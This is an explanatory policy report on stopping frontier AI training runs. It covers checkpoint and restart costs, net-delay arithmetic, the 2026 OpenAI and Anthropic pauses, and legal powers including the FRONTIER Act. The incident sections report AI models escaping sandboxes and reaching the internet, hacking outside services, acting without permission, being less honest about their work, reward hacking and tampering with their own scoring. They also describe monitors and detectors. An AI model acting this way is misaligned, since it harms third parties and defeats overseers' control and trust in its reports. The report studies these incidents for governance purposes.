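# Stopping dangerous AI training runs: the options, how long they hold, and what delay is worth

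## What is a training run, and what is lost when it stops?

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an artificial intelligence (AI) model. This report concerns the runs behind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. These runs use thousands of specialised chips, in one or more datacentres, for days to months. The company that started a run can stop it. In principle, a government with authority over the company, a group of states acting under an agreement, or a hostile state can also stop it. How much a stop achieves depends on what the developer still has afterwards.

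### How developers make a frontier model

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At the start, the weights are essentially random and the output is gibberish. The chips then work through an enormous body of text, cut into word fragments called tokens. In each round, called a step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

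Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats the step hundreds of thousands of times. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from a group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the process in unusual detail. The group pretrained its largest model for 450,000 steps on about 15 trillion tokens. This stage gave the model most of its knowledge and used most of the compute (the computing power spent on the job). A shorter "mid-training" stage followed, with more carefully chosen data and longer documents.

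In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as finding an answer with a search engine. A checking program scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The length of this stage varies a lot. The K2 Team needed about five days for their largest model, while the company Reflection ran it for four weeks on some 10,500 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes over 100 million attempts and reports that capabilities were still rising with more compute. An authority that looked only for long pretraining runs could therefore miss a stage that adds considerably to what the model can do.

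The software saves checkpoints throughout training. A full checkpoint holds the current weights, the optimiser state (running averages that determine how far each weight moves at the next step) and the position reached in the training data. Each stage of training starts from the checkpoint left by the previous stage. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, kept roughly one in twenty long term, and copied completed checkpoints to commercial storage outside the cluster. The final weights of their largest model take up 758 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive.

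Running a trained model is called inference, and it needs far less hardware than training. The same K2 model can run on a server with several GPUs.

### Why some people want to stop a run before the model exists

A training run is considered dangerous because of what the resulting model could do. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give a fairly standard list of dangers in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. A model might help malicious people design new biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks on infrastructure. It might pursue goals that its makers never intended and escape their control. It might also be good enough at AI research to help build its successors faster, which would leave less time to deal with the other dangers. The paper also lists war between states racing for AI and extreme concentration of power. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence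 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an international halt.

A training run is dangerous when there is good reason to expect it to produce a model with capabilities of this kind. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so whoever stops a run early acts on a forecast. Rules tend to use the amount of compute as a stand-in for danger, partly because compute is easier to define. Barnett and colleagues judge that compute thresholds face no technical hurdle, while measurable thresholds for capabilities still need significant work.

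The case for acting early is that a model's weights are a file that can be copied. Barnett and colleagues argue that once thieves or the public have a copy, preventing its use becomes very difficult, and that one way to stop a model from spreading is to make sure nobody trains it. Before training, an authority has to watch a limited number of very large clusters, but afterwards it may have to watch everyone who could run a copy on much smaller machines. Barnett and colleagues expect controls at that point to be far more invasive, and possibly to fail altogether.

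Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go much further. They regard human extinction as the default result of building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) in the near term. They want a halt until the field has justified confidence that it can proceed safely, which they think could take decades. Many AI researchers reject the extinction forecast, but the argument about copying does not depend on it and applies just as well to a model whose only dangerous capability is breaking into computers. A halt would also delay the benefits of AI, a drawback Barnett and Scher acknowledge.

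### Five things an intervention can affect

An intervention in a frontier project can affect the running process, the chips, the saved weights, the people and their methods, or the supply of new chips. Barnett and colleagues list measures for all of these, from controls inside datacentres to inspections of chip factories and limits on research.

| What the intervention affects | Examples | What the developer still has |
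|---|---|---|
| The running process | A company's own pause; an order to stop | Chips, checkpoints, staff, methods and chip deliveries |
| The chips | Seizure; limits built into the hardware; destruction | Checkpoints, staff and methods, and perhaps access to other chips |
| The saved weights | Deletion; locked custody | Chips, staff and methods, with which to train again |
| The people and their methods | A ban on certain research; secrecy rules | Chips and weights, with fewer people able to improve them |
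| The supply of new chips | Export controls; closure of chip factories | Everything the developer already owns |

Suppose an order halts a training run and does nothing else. The chips are idle but intact, and the owner can switch them to inference or to another project. The latest checkpoint is in storage, probably with a copy elsewhere. The engineers still know what they knew before the halt, and new chips will still be delivered. If the order lapses after a week, the run resumes from the checkpoint.

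A stopped run can also resume on different machines. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training system, WeChat-YATT, whose checkpoints can resume on clusters with a different number of GPUs. Someone who has only the weights, rather than a complete checkpoint, can evidently continue too. The K2 Team discarded the optimiser state partway through pretraining and began the second phase from the weights alone, with a 1,000-step warm-up in a phase of 240,000 steps. The run finished, but the team changed the training data at the same time, so the effect of losing the optimiser state can't be isolated from their figures.

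A partly trained model can still be used. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints from six models, including intermediate ones from every stage, for others to load and study. If a run is halted during reinforcement learning, the pretrained model already exists and can be run, copied or trained further. Whether that matters depends on how far the run had got.

Taking away more than the running process should delay a project for longer, because the developer must then rebuild what was lost. How much longer is poorly understood. Barnett and Scher's open research questions include how long a given actor would need, from different starting points, to make its own AI chips, build a datacentre or reach a particular level of capability.

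### What one interruption costs

The cost of stopping the process alone is easier to work out. Let the software save a checkpoint every *T* hours, and let a restart take *r* hours. If the interruption is equally likely at any moment, the work done since the last checkpoint lies anywhere between zero and *T* hours, so on average the chips must redo *T*/2 hours of it. The average cost is therefore

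*T*/2 + *r*.

If a run saves a checkpoint every hour and takes half an hour to restart, each stop loses one hour on average, half of it spent repeating work and half restarting. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovery from failures, divides the lost time in the same way and warns that failures in large clusters can come in bursts.

Hardware fails often in real training runs, so their records offer a check on the worked example. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, and software handled nearly all of the rest. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. More than 90% of the elapsed time still went on useful training, so Meta lost less than 130 of the 1,296 hours. That is under 17 minutes per interruption, even if interruptions caused all of the loss.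 At an hour each, they would have taken up 36% of the period, so the worked example is too pessimistic for a well-run cluster, even one from two years ago.

A smaller cluster gives a more direct test of the formula. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analysed a system of 504 GPUs that saved a checkpoint every 2.23 hours during its main phase. The formula predicts 1.1 hours of repeated work per failure, and the measured average over 23 abnormal endings was 0.98 hours. Loading everything again took a mean of 33 minutes, but a restart also includes the time needed to deal with the fault. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery, so *r* can easily be the larger term.

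In the same data, operators who ended a run themselves shortly after a checkpoint lost only three to six minutes of work. A company that knows a stop is coming can save first, which eliminates the *T*/2 of lost work and leaves only the length of the stop plus the restart.

Developers also have a strong reason to keep *T* short. Call the time needed to save a checkpoint *δ*, and the average time between failures *M*. Saving takes up a fraction *δ*/*T* of the run, while repeated work takes up about *T*/2*M*. Longer intervals reduce the first cost and raise the second, and the sum is smallest when

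*T* = √(2*δM*).

Lablup estimated *δ* at 18 seconds and *M* at 56 hours for its main phase, which gives an ideal interval of about 45 minutes, a third of the interval in use. Larger clusters fail more often, which lowers *M* and shortens the ideal interval. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves the state of training after every step and slows training by less than 1%. ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, used the paper's wider recovery system for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs and kept up to 97% of the time productive. About one in six incidents on its training platform was an engineer stopping a job on purpose to change the code or the data. The tools that restart a run after a broken chip or a code change would work equally well after a pause.

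Scale does make recovery harder. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Meta, reports 95–97% productive time with about 32,000 GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, it estimates a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Letting unaffected groups of GPUs keep training while the damaged group recovers raises that to 80%. Failures can therefore slow a very large run badly, but that takes about 80 failures a day, and this method recovers much of the lost time. Reinforcement learning adds other difficulties because more separate programs must work together. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes several kinds of interruption at that stage, including faulty memory and network failures, and the restarts that followed.

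One lost hour is less than 0.1% of a 54-day run. A worthwhile delay must come from keeping the run stopped or from affecting something else in the table above.

### Stoppage, net delay, usable time and prevention

A long stop does not necessarily cause a long delay, because a project can make progress while its main run is idle. Such gains are often expressed as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. A developer with 1.25 times the chips, and methods that get 1.6 times as much from each chip, has twice the effective compute.

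This report uses four more terms to distinguish the outcomes. These are working definitions, and other writers use some of the terms more loosely.

- *Stoppage* is the time for which a run or project is actually halted.
- *Net delay* is how much later the dangerous capability arrives, from whichever developer gets there first, than it would have done without the intervention.
- *Usable time* is the part of the net delay in which people can do work that lowers the risk, and in fact do it.
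- *Prevention* means that nobody ever builds the dangerous capability, or that nobody builds it until they can do so safely.

Halting a training run can delay the model by less time than the halt lasts. Suppose a company is four months from finishing a dangerous model when a government halts the run for six months. During the halt, the company's researchers improve their methods and new chips arrive, doubling its effective compute. The remaining work then takes two months instead of four, so the model is ready in month eight instead of month four. The stoppage is six months, but the net delay is four. In general, the net delay is *S* + *w*′ − *w*, where *S* is the length of the stoppage in months, *w* is the months of work left when the halt starts, and *w*′ is the months of work left when it ends. Here that is 6 + 2 − 4 = 4.

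Now suppose the order also seals the half-finished model for three months, and the company's safety team cannot work without access to it. The team then has five working months before the model is ready, compared with four if nobody had intervened, so the order adds one month of usable time. None of this prevents the model from arriving, and nothing guarantees that it will be safe.

The numbers could be different. If the intervention also takes away chips or scatters the staff, *w*′ may be larger than *w*, which would make the net delay longer than the stoppage. If a rival unaffected by the order would reach the same capability in month five, the net delay is one month, whatever the halted company does. By then, the halted company's safety team has had two months of work instead of four, so it is worse off than if the run had never stopped.

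## What has happened when AI companies stopped their own training?

A company needs no law, treaty or inspector to stop its own training run, so a voluntary pause is the simplest option. Until 2026 there was very little experience to judge it by. In 2023 AI researchers called for a six-month pause on more powerful models, but no leading company took up the idea. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, declined to sign their letter, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both halted parts of their training.

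| Company | What stopped | Length | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | By 18 August |
| OpenAI, summer | The start of its largest planned RL run | Not disclosed | 28 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | Up to 11 days | 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL on unreleased models | "Several weeks" | Mostly by 31 August |
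| Anthropic, from November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Planned for January 2027 |

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives a second reason for slowing down, which was early evidence that Astra, a model then in preparation, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability in the company's safety rules.

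OpenAI first cut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed each job and decided which could resume. The company also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout. The largest planned RL run had not begun, so holding it back delayed its start but lost no work. OpenAI lifted that hold on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

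The engineers used the time to isolate risky jobs from the internet and from each other, and to extend automated monitoring to all RL and testing in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers.

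That overhead may well delay OpenAI more than the pause did. RL depends on inference because the model has to generate its attempts. If an RL run consisted entirely of monitored inference on a fixed set of chips, each week's work would take 1.2 weeks, so ten weeks' work would take two extra weeks. The actual delay should be smaller, since updating the weights doesn't need this monitoring and OpenAI can add chips. But the overhead continues after the restart, so the delay keeps growing.

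The second pause began after an agent (a model carrying out a task with tools) reached the internet on 20 September from an OpenAI training run that was supposed to have no access. Someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed and ending the run by hand took over two hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. OpenAI abandoned the model involved.

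It then paused all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. The company set two conditions for resuming, which *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes: it had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and to do more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break its own defences. These were more definite than the August conditions, which had asked for "more evidence of alignment" before the largest run could proceed. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its makers intend.)

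OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of the frontier models on 1 October, which it described as "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune. That count starts from the incident, but OpenAI's account says it decided on the wider pause later, so some of the work may have stopped for less time. Some syndicated reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, misprint the incident's date as 2 September, which would make the pause look a month long.

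During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environment. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that they found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it repaired before restarting. This was usable time as defined earlier, but it required an exception to the pause so that the testing agents could run. In August too, OpenAI had moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. A halt that locked everyone out of the models would have prevented much of this work.

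The company disclosed the restart only on 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the most capable models were still idle. One change has outlasted the pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, states that frontier training should now take place with no live internet access.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe.

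OpenAI told the newspaper that this model was not among those covered by the pause. The company hoped to keep the base model (the product of pretraining), put it through further RL and build future versions of GPT-6 from it. So it gave up one release and some weeks of RL but kept the base model, which would have taken longest to replace.

The decision can be described as either a safety measure or ordinary quality control. In a television interview that Mowshowitz describes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated it as normal business because the model would not have been good for users. By November OpenAI was listing it as an example of how it paces development. The decision spared users a model that deceived them more often. It delays the next model in the line only by however much longer the extra RL takes than the work OpenAI would have done anyway, and nobody outside the company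 can tell how long that is.

### Anthropic's rollback, freeze and delays

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes several interventions, some of which predate that summer's incidents. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly. They discarded three days of RL, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The checkpoints that make a halted run easy to resume also let developers undo a mistake while losing fairly little work.

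In April, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments, the tasks and scoring programs used in reinforcement learning, for about a month. It does not report that training itself stopped. Reviewers found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated the faulty ones only after repairs. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set criteria for each team to meet before returning to its normal work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these transfers together with the summer pause, but according to Anthropic's post they were part of a security effort that began in April.

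An experiment gives some idea of how useful the repairs were. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model attacked other systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did nothing as bad. Faulty environments can evidently do damage, so removing them is a sensible use of a pause. But the experiment doesn't measure how much the April work achieved, because Anthropic didn't train a comparison model on the environments exactly as they were before the repairs.

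The summer pause followed cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Fortune*. Anthropic used the time to build an automated detector for models that probe or try to leave their test environment. By 31 August most RL was running again, but some environments were still off pending a manual review or a better version of the detector.

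Training therefore resumed after several weeks, which was enough time for Anthropic to add a safeguard but not to explain why the models had behaved as they did, and the company didn't claim otherwise. In a September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had since added tests for the behaviour, but called the wider problem "unsettled science".

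The delay announced on 30 November was the first in the series not prompted by an incident. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay if safety work falls short, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that more than 100 additional employees are moving to alignment, security and related work. Anthropic has also set up restricted clusters that should make weights harder to steal. Stopping before pretraining also means there is no partly trained model to steal.

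The net delay could still be shorter than six weeks, because research on methods can continue before January. Moving senior staff away from training tends to lengthen the delay. Anthropic has published too little for anyone to estimate the net effect.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help with research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Older models can presumably keep helping during those 14 days, so the rule should delay progress by less than two weeks per model. The wait mainly gives staff time to examine a new model before it starts influencing the next one.

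### What outsiders could check

As of early December 2026, no outside evaluator appears to have publicly confirmed that any of the repairs made during these pauses work. The closest thing to a check is a review by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks. Each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They found several flaws in the company's monitoring of its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

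The review assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already extending it. The review ended almost six weeks before the September incident, so it provides no evidence about the repairs that followed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information.

Anthropic's delay is hard to check for a different reason. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough for training to start. The post also supplies the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month",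 and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing also makes the November announcement look less new than the headlines suggested.

Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Under the arrangement Amodei outlined in September, they can publish their findings without the company's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). People with that access could compare the original schedule with the actual start. METR has already used Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews to estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, six weeks in late 2026 bring as much progress of this kind as twelve weeks did in late 2025, which makes the pause more valuable but also means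 the company gives up more by pausing.

### Why no company wants to stop for long

Leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei himself noted when he called six weeks "substantial". The gap sets a limit on what one of them can achieve alone. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead of the next company and stops for *S* months, with the same amount of work left afterwards. The dangerous capability then arrives when the first of the two companies reaches it, so

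net delay = the smaller of *S* and *L*.

If the leading company is three months ahead, a six-week pause delays the capability by six weeks, but a one-year pause delays it by only three months. If the company in second place pauses alone, the capability isn't delayed at all. The pause may still prevent an accident in that company's own datacentre, which was the immediate purpose of the summer and September halts.

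The formula assumes that the rival carries on at its own pace. 80,000 Hours (2026), a career advice group focused on AI risk, expects the commercial penalty for pausing to grow. If OpenAI stopped for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month on it. If a competitor's AI could do all AI research, a one-month pause might put the company that paused several months behind, and it might never catch up. Nobody has demonstrated that degree of automation, though OpenAI says its agents already put in about three days of work for each day its human researchers work.

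Rivals released models during the halts of 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. The pause can't have caused that launch, since the model must already have been nearly finished, but it shows how little relief from competition a company gets. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic use its advantage to hold back larger models until about the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. On 9 November Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

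The same pressure shows in the companies' rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safety beforehand. *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a gu-log blog post from that week, notes that no rival had made a matching promise. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), from the news site Semafor, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is defensible under the formula above, since a company with no lead gains no delay by stopping. But it also means the company would not pause when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

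OpenAI added a related clause to its safety rules in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, it lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause concerns safeguards in general, but a company has less commercial reason to pause and build them if a rival's conduct can lower the standard they have to meet. Neither company's rules stopped it from pausing in 2026, and most of Anthropic's interventions came after it had dropped the pledge. The pledge would have mattered for a longer and more costly halt, which no company has yet attempted.

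Both companies say their pauses set them back significantly. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. His best example is Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June, probably losing much of a lead of several months. Neither company has published a figure. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and reduce revenue, but investors didn't punish the delay, and its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the November announcement. The rise is poor evidence that they welcomed the delay, because an index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy.

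Amodei argues more broadly that a leading company can get competitors to copy its responsible practices, because recruits and customers favour such practices. If rivals copied a pause in the same way, the net delay could exceed the company's original lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to stay ahead also encourages others to race, and that a company in second place can set a good example too. The events of 2026 fit either view. Two rivals paused within weeks of each other, but both had just had serious incidents of their own, which were reason enough to pause without any imitation.

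An explicit agreement would address the problem more directly, but competitors that agree to slow their products risk breaking antitrust law. In September Amodei proposed common limits on the pace of progress and acknowledged that these would need a US government waiver. Infobae noted then that Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to give evaluators access. By the end of November Anthropic had added the six-week delay and the 14-day wait, and Amodei was asking Congress to impose longer waits on every frontier developer. He still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

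## Can a government order a company to stop training?

A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants. A government could in principle stop a company that wants to continue, along with its domestic competitors. Whether existing law allows this depends on what the government wants to stop. A ban on selling or using a finished model leaves the developer free to train the next one. An order to halt a training run prevents the developer from finishing the model. A licensing rule, which requires developers to get permission before starting a run, applies before there are any weights to copy or steal.

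No major jurisdiction appears to have a law that expressly lets officials halt a run or license one in advance.

| Jurisdiction | Stop sale or use of a model | Halt a training run | Require permission for a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Partly, through export licences | No express power | No |
| California, New York, Illinois | No express power | No express power | No |
| European Union | Yes, within the EU market | Probably not for a new model | No |
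| China | Yes, for services offered to the public | No express power in its AI rules | No |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used a law written for exports to force a leading AI model offline. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to selected customers.

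The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main demand, a licence for any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" of the models to any destination or foreign person. The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular item without setting a general rule. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies as his authority. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm analysis in National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends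 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

US law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as a "deemed export". The letter therefore covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's offices as well as a customer in Toronto. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. By its own account it had hundreds of millions of users, and many companies used software that sent the model requests automatically. To check users' nationality, Anthropic would have had to check those companies' staff too. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

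Anthropic's technical staff met officials the following Monday. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the order before he withdrew it.

Anthropic objected to the procedure, not to government control itself. It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Both sides had an arguable legal case. The 2018 act calls for public notice and comment when the government identifies an emerging technology, which a letter sent on a Friday afternoon can't provide. But the act also allows interim controls by letter. It is also unclear whether someone who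 queries a model on Anthropic's servers has received an export, since the weights stay on those servers.

Accounts of the motive differ. According to Bloomberg, the letter gave no explanation beyond citing laws on use by foreign military intelligence. Reuters reported that Lutnick raised the risk of exploitation by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia (cited in Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). Anthropic believed the trigger was a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattack work. It said the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws and that other public models could be made to do much the same.

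Some suspicion of retaliation was inevitable. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic had sued. The dispute was a possible motive, but the models' hacking ability was also a real concern, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

The letter concerned access to finished models, so Anthropic could legally have started training a successor that same evening. A similar letter about an unfinished model might obstruct training, because foreign researchers would need licences to work on the model. The Commerce Department could do this without any authority to stop a training run, but a company with enough American staff could carry on.

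Other federal measures are weaker. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release, but companies could decline to take part. The accord he signed with six technology executives in September is also voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

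### Europe, the American states and China

The European Commission has much clearer authority over finished models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

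Article 93 of the EU AI Act does not mention halting a training run. The Commission may well learn of a run in time to act, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market. For a completely new model, the Commission can probably do little more than warn the company that it may be unable to sell the model in Europe. The Commission has a better case when a company is doing more reinforcement learning on a model already on sale, since it could describe a halt as a way of reducing risk. A company that kept a new model for its own research might avoid these rules altogether.

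California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups Illinois' SB 315 with these two laws in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill. None of the three appears to let a state halt training.

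California has an indirect way to press a company to stop training. If a company's published framework promises to stop under certain conditions, the state could fine it up to $1 million for breaking that promise. But the company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes a justification, so the state could do little to enforce a promise like the one Anthropic dropped in February. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before starting a training run, to be able to shut it down, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

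China requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. Its 2023 rules don't cover AI that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. The Chinese state can probably do more than its written rules provide for, because officials have many informal ways to make a company stop.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill now before Congress would give the federal government an express power to stop training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the House in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model if the secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident causing more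 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip both if the danger was too close. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. That would leave between five and seven days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed, and the secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

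A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days. Together, the two orders could stop a run for 135 days. The secretary could renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

An order would bind the company's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped it evade the suspension, so the company could not escape by handing a checkpoint to a subsidiary. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs or weights. It would not confiscate chips or stop new ones from arriving. Suppose the run had three months left when the order came, and better methods and extra chips cut that to two months by the time the order lapsed. A stoppage of four and a half months would then delay the run's completion by three and a half months.

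It is unclear whether the bill covers a new model that is still being trained. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. More reinforcement learning on such a model clearly qualifies, but a new model halfway through pretraining might not have reached the threshold. The definition of a developer includes a company that has "initiated" the training of a frontier model, so a court might accept an order issued before the model reaches the threshold. Congress could remove the doubt with a small amendment.

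A more serious weakness is that regulators could raise the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. If better methods halve that to 0.75 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the emergency power no longer applies.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $1.35 billion for a single violation lasting all 135 days. A company that spends tens of billions might conceivably accept that to win a race. Its executives would probably worry more about prison, since wilful violations carry sentences of up to ten years.

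The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might not have prevented the June letter, though, because a secretary could argue that foreign espionage is a different ground.

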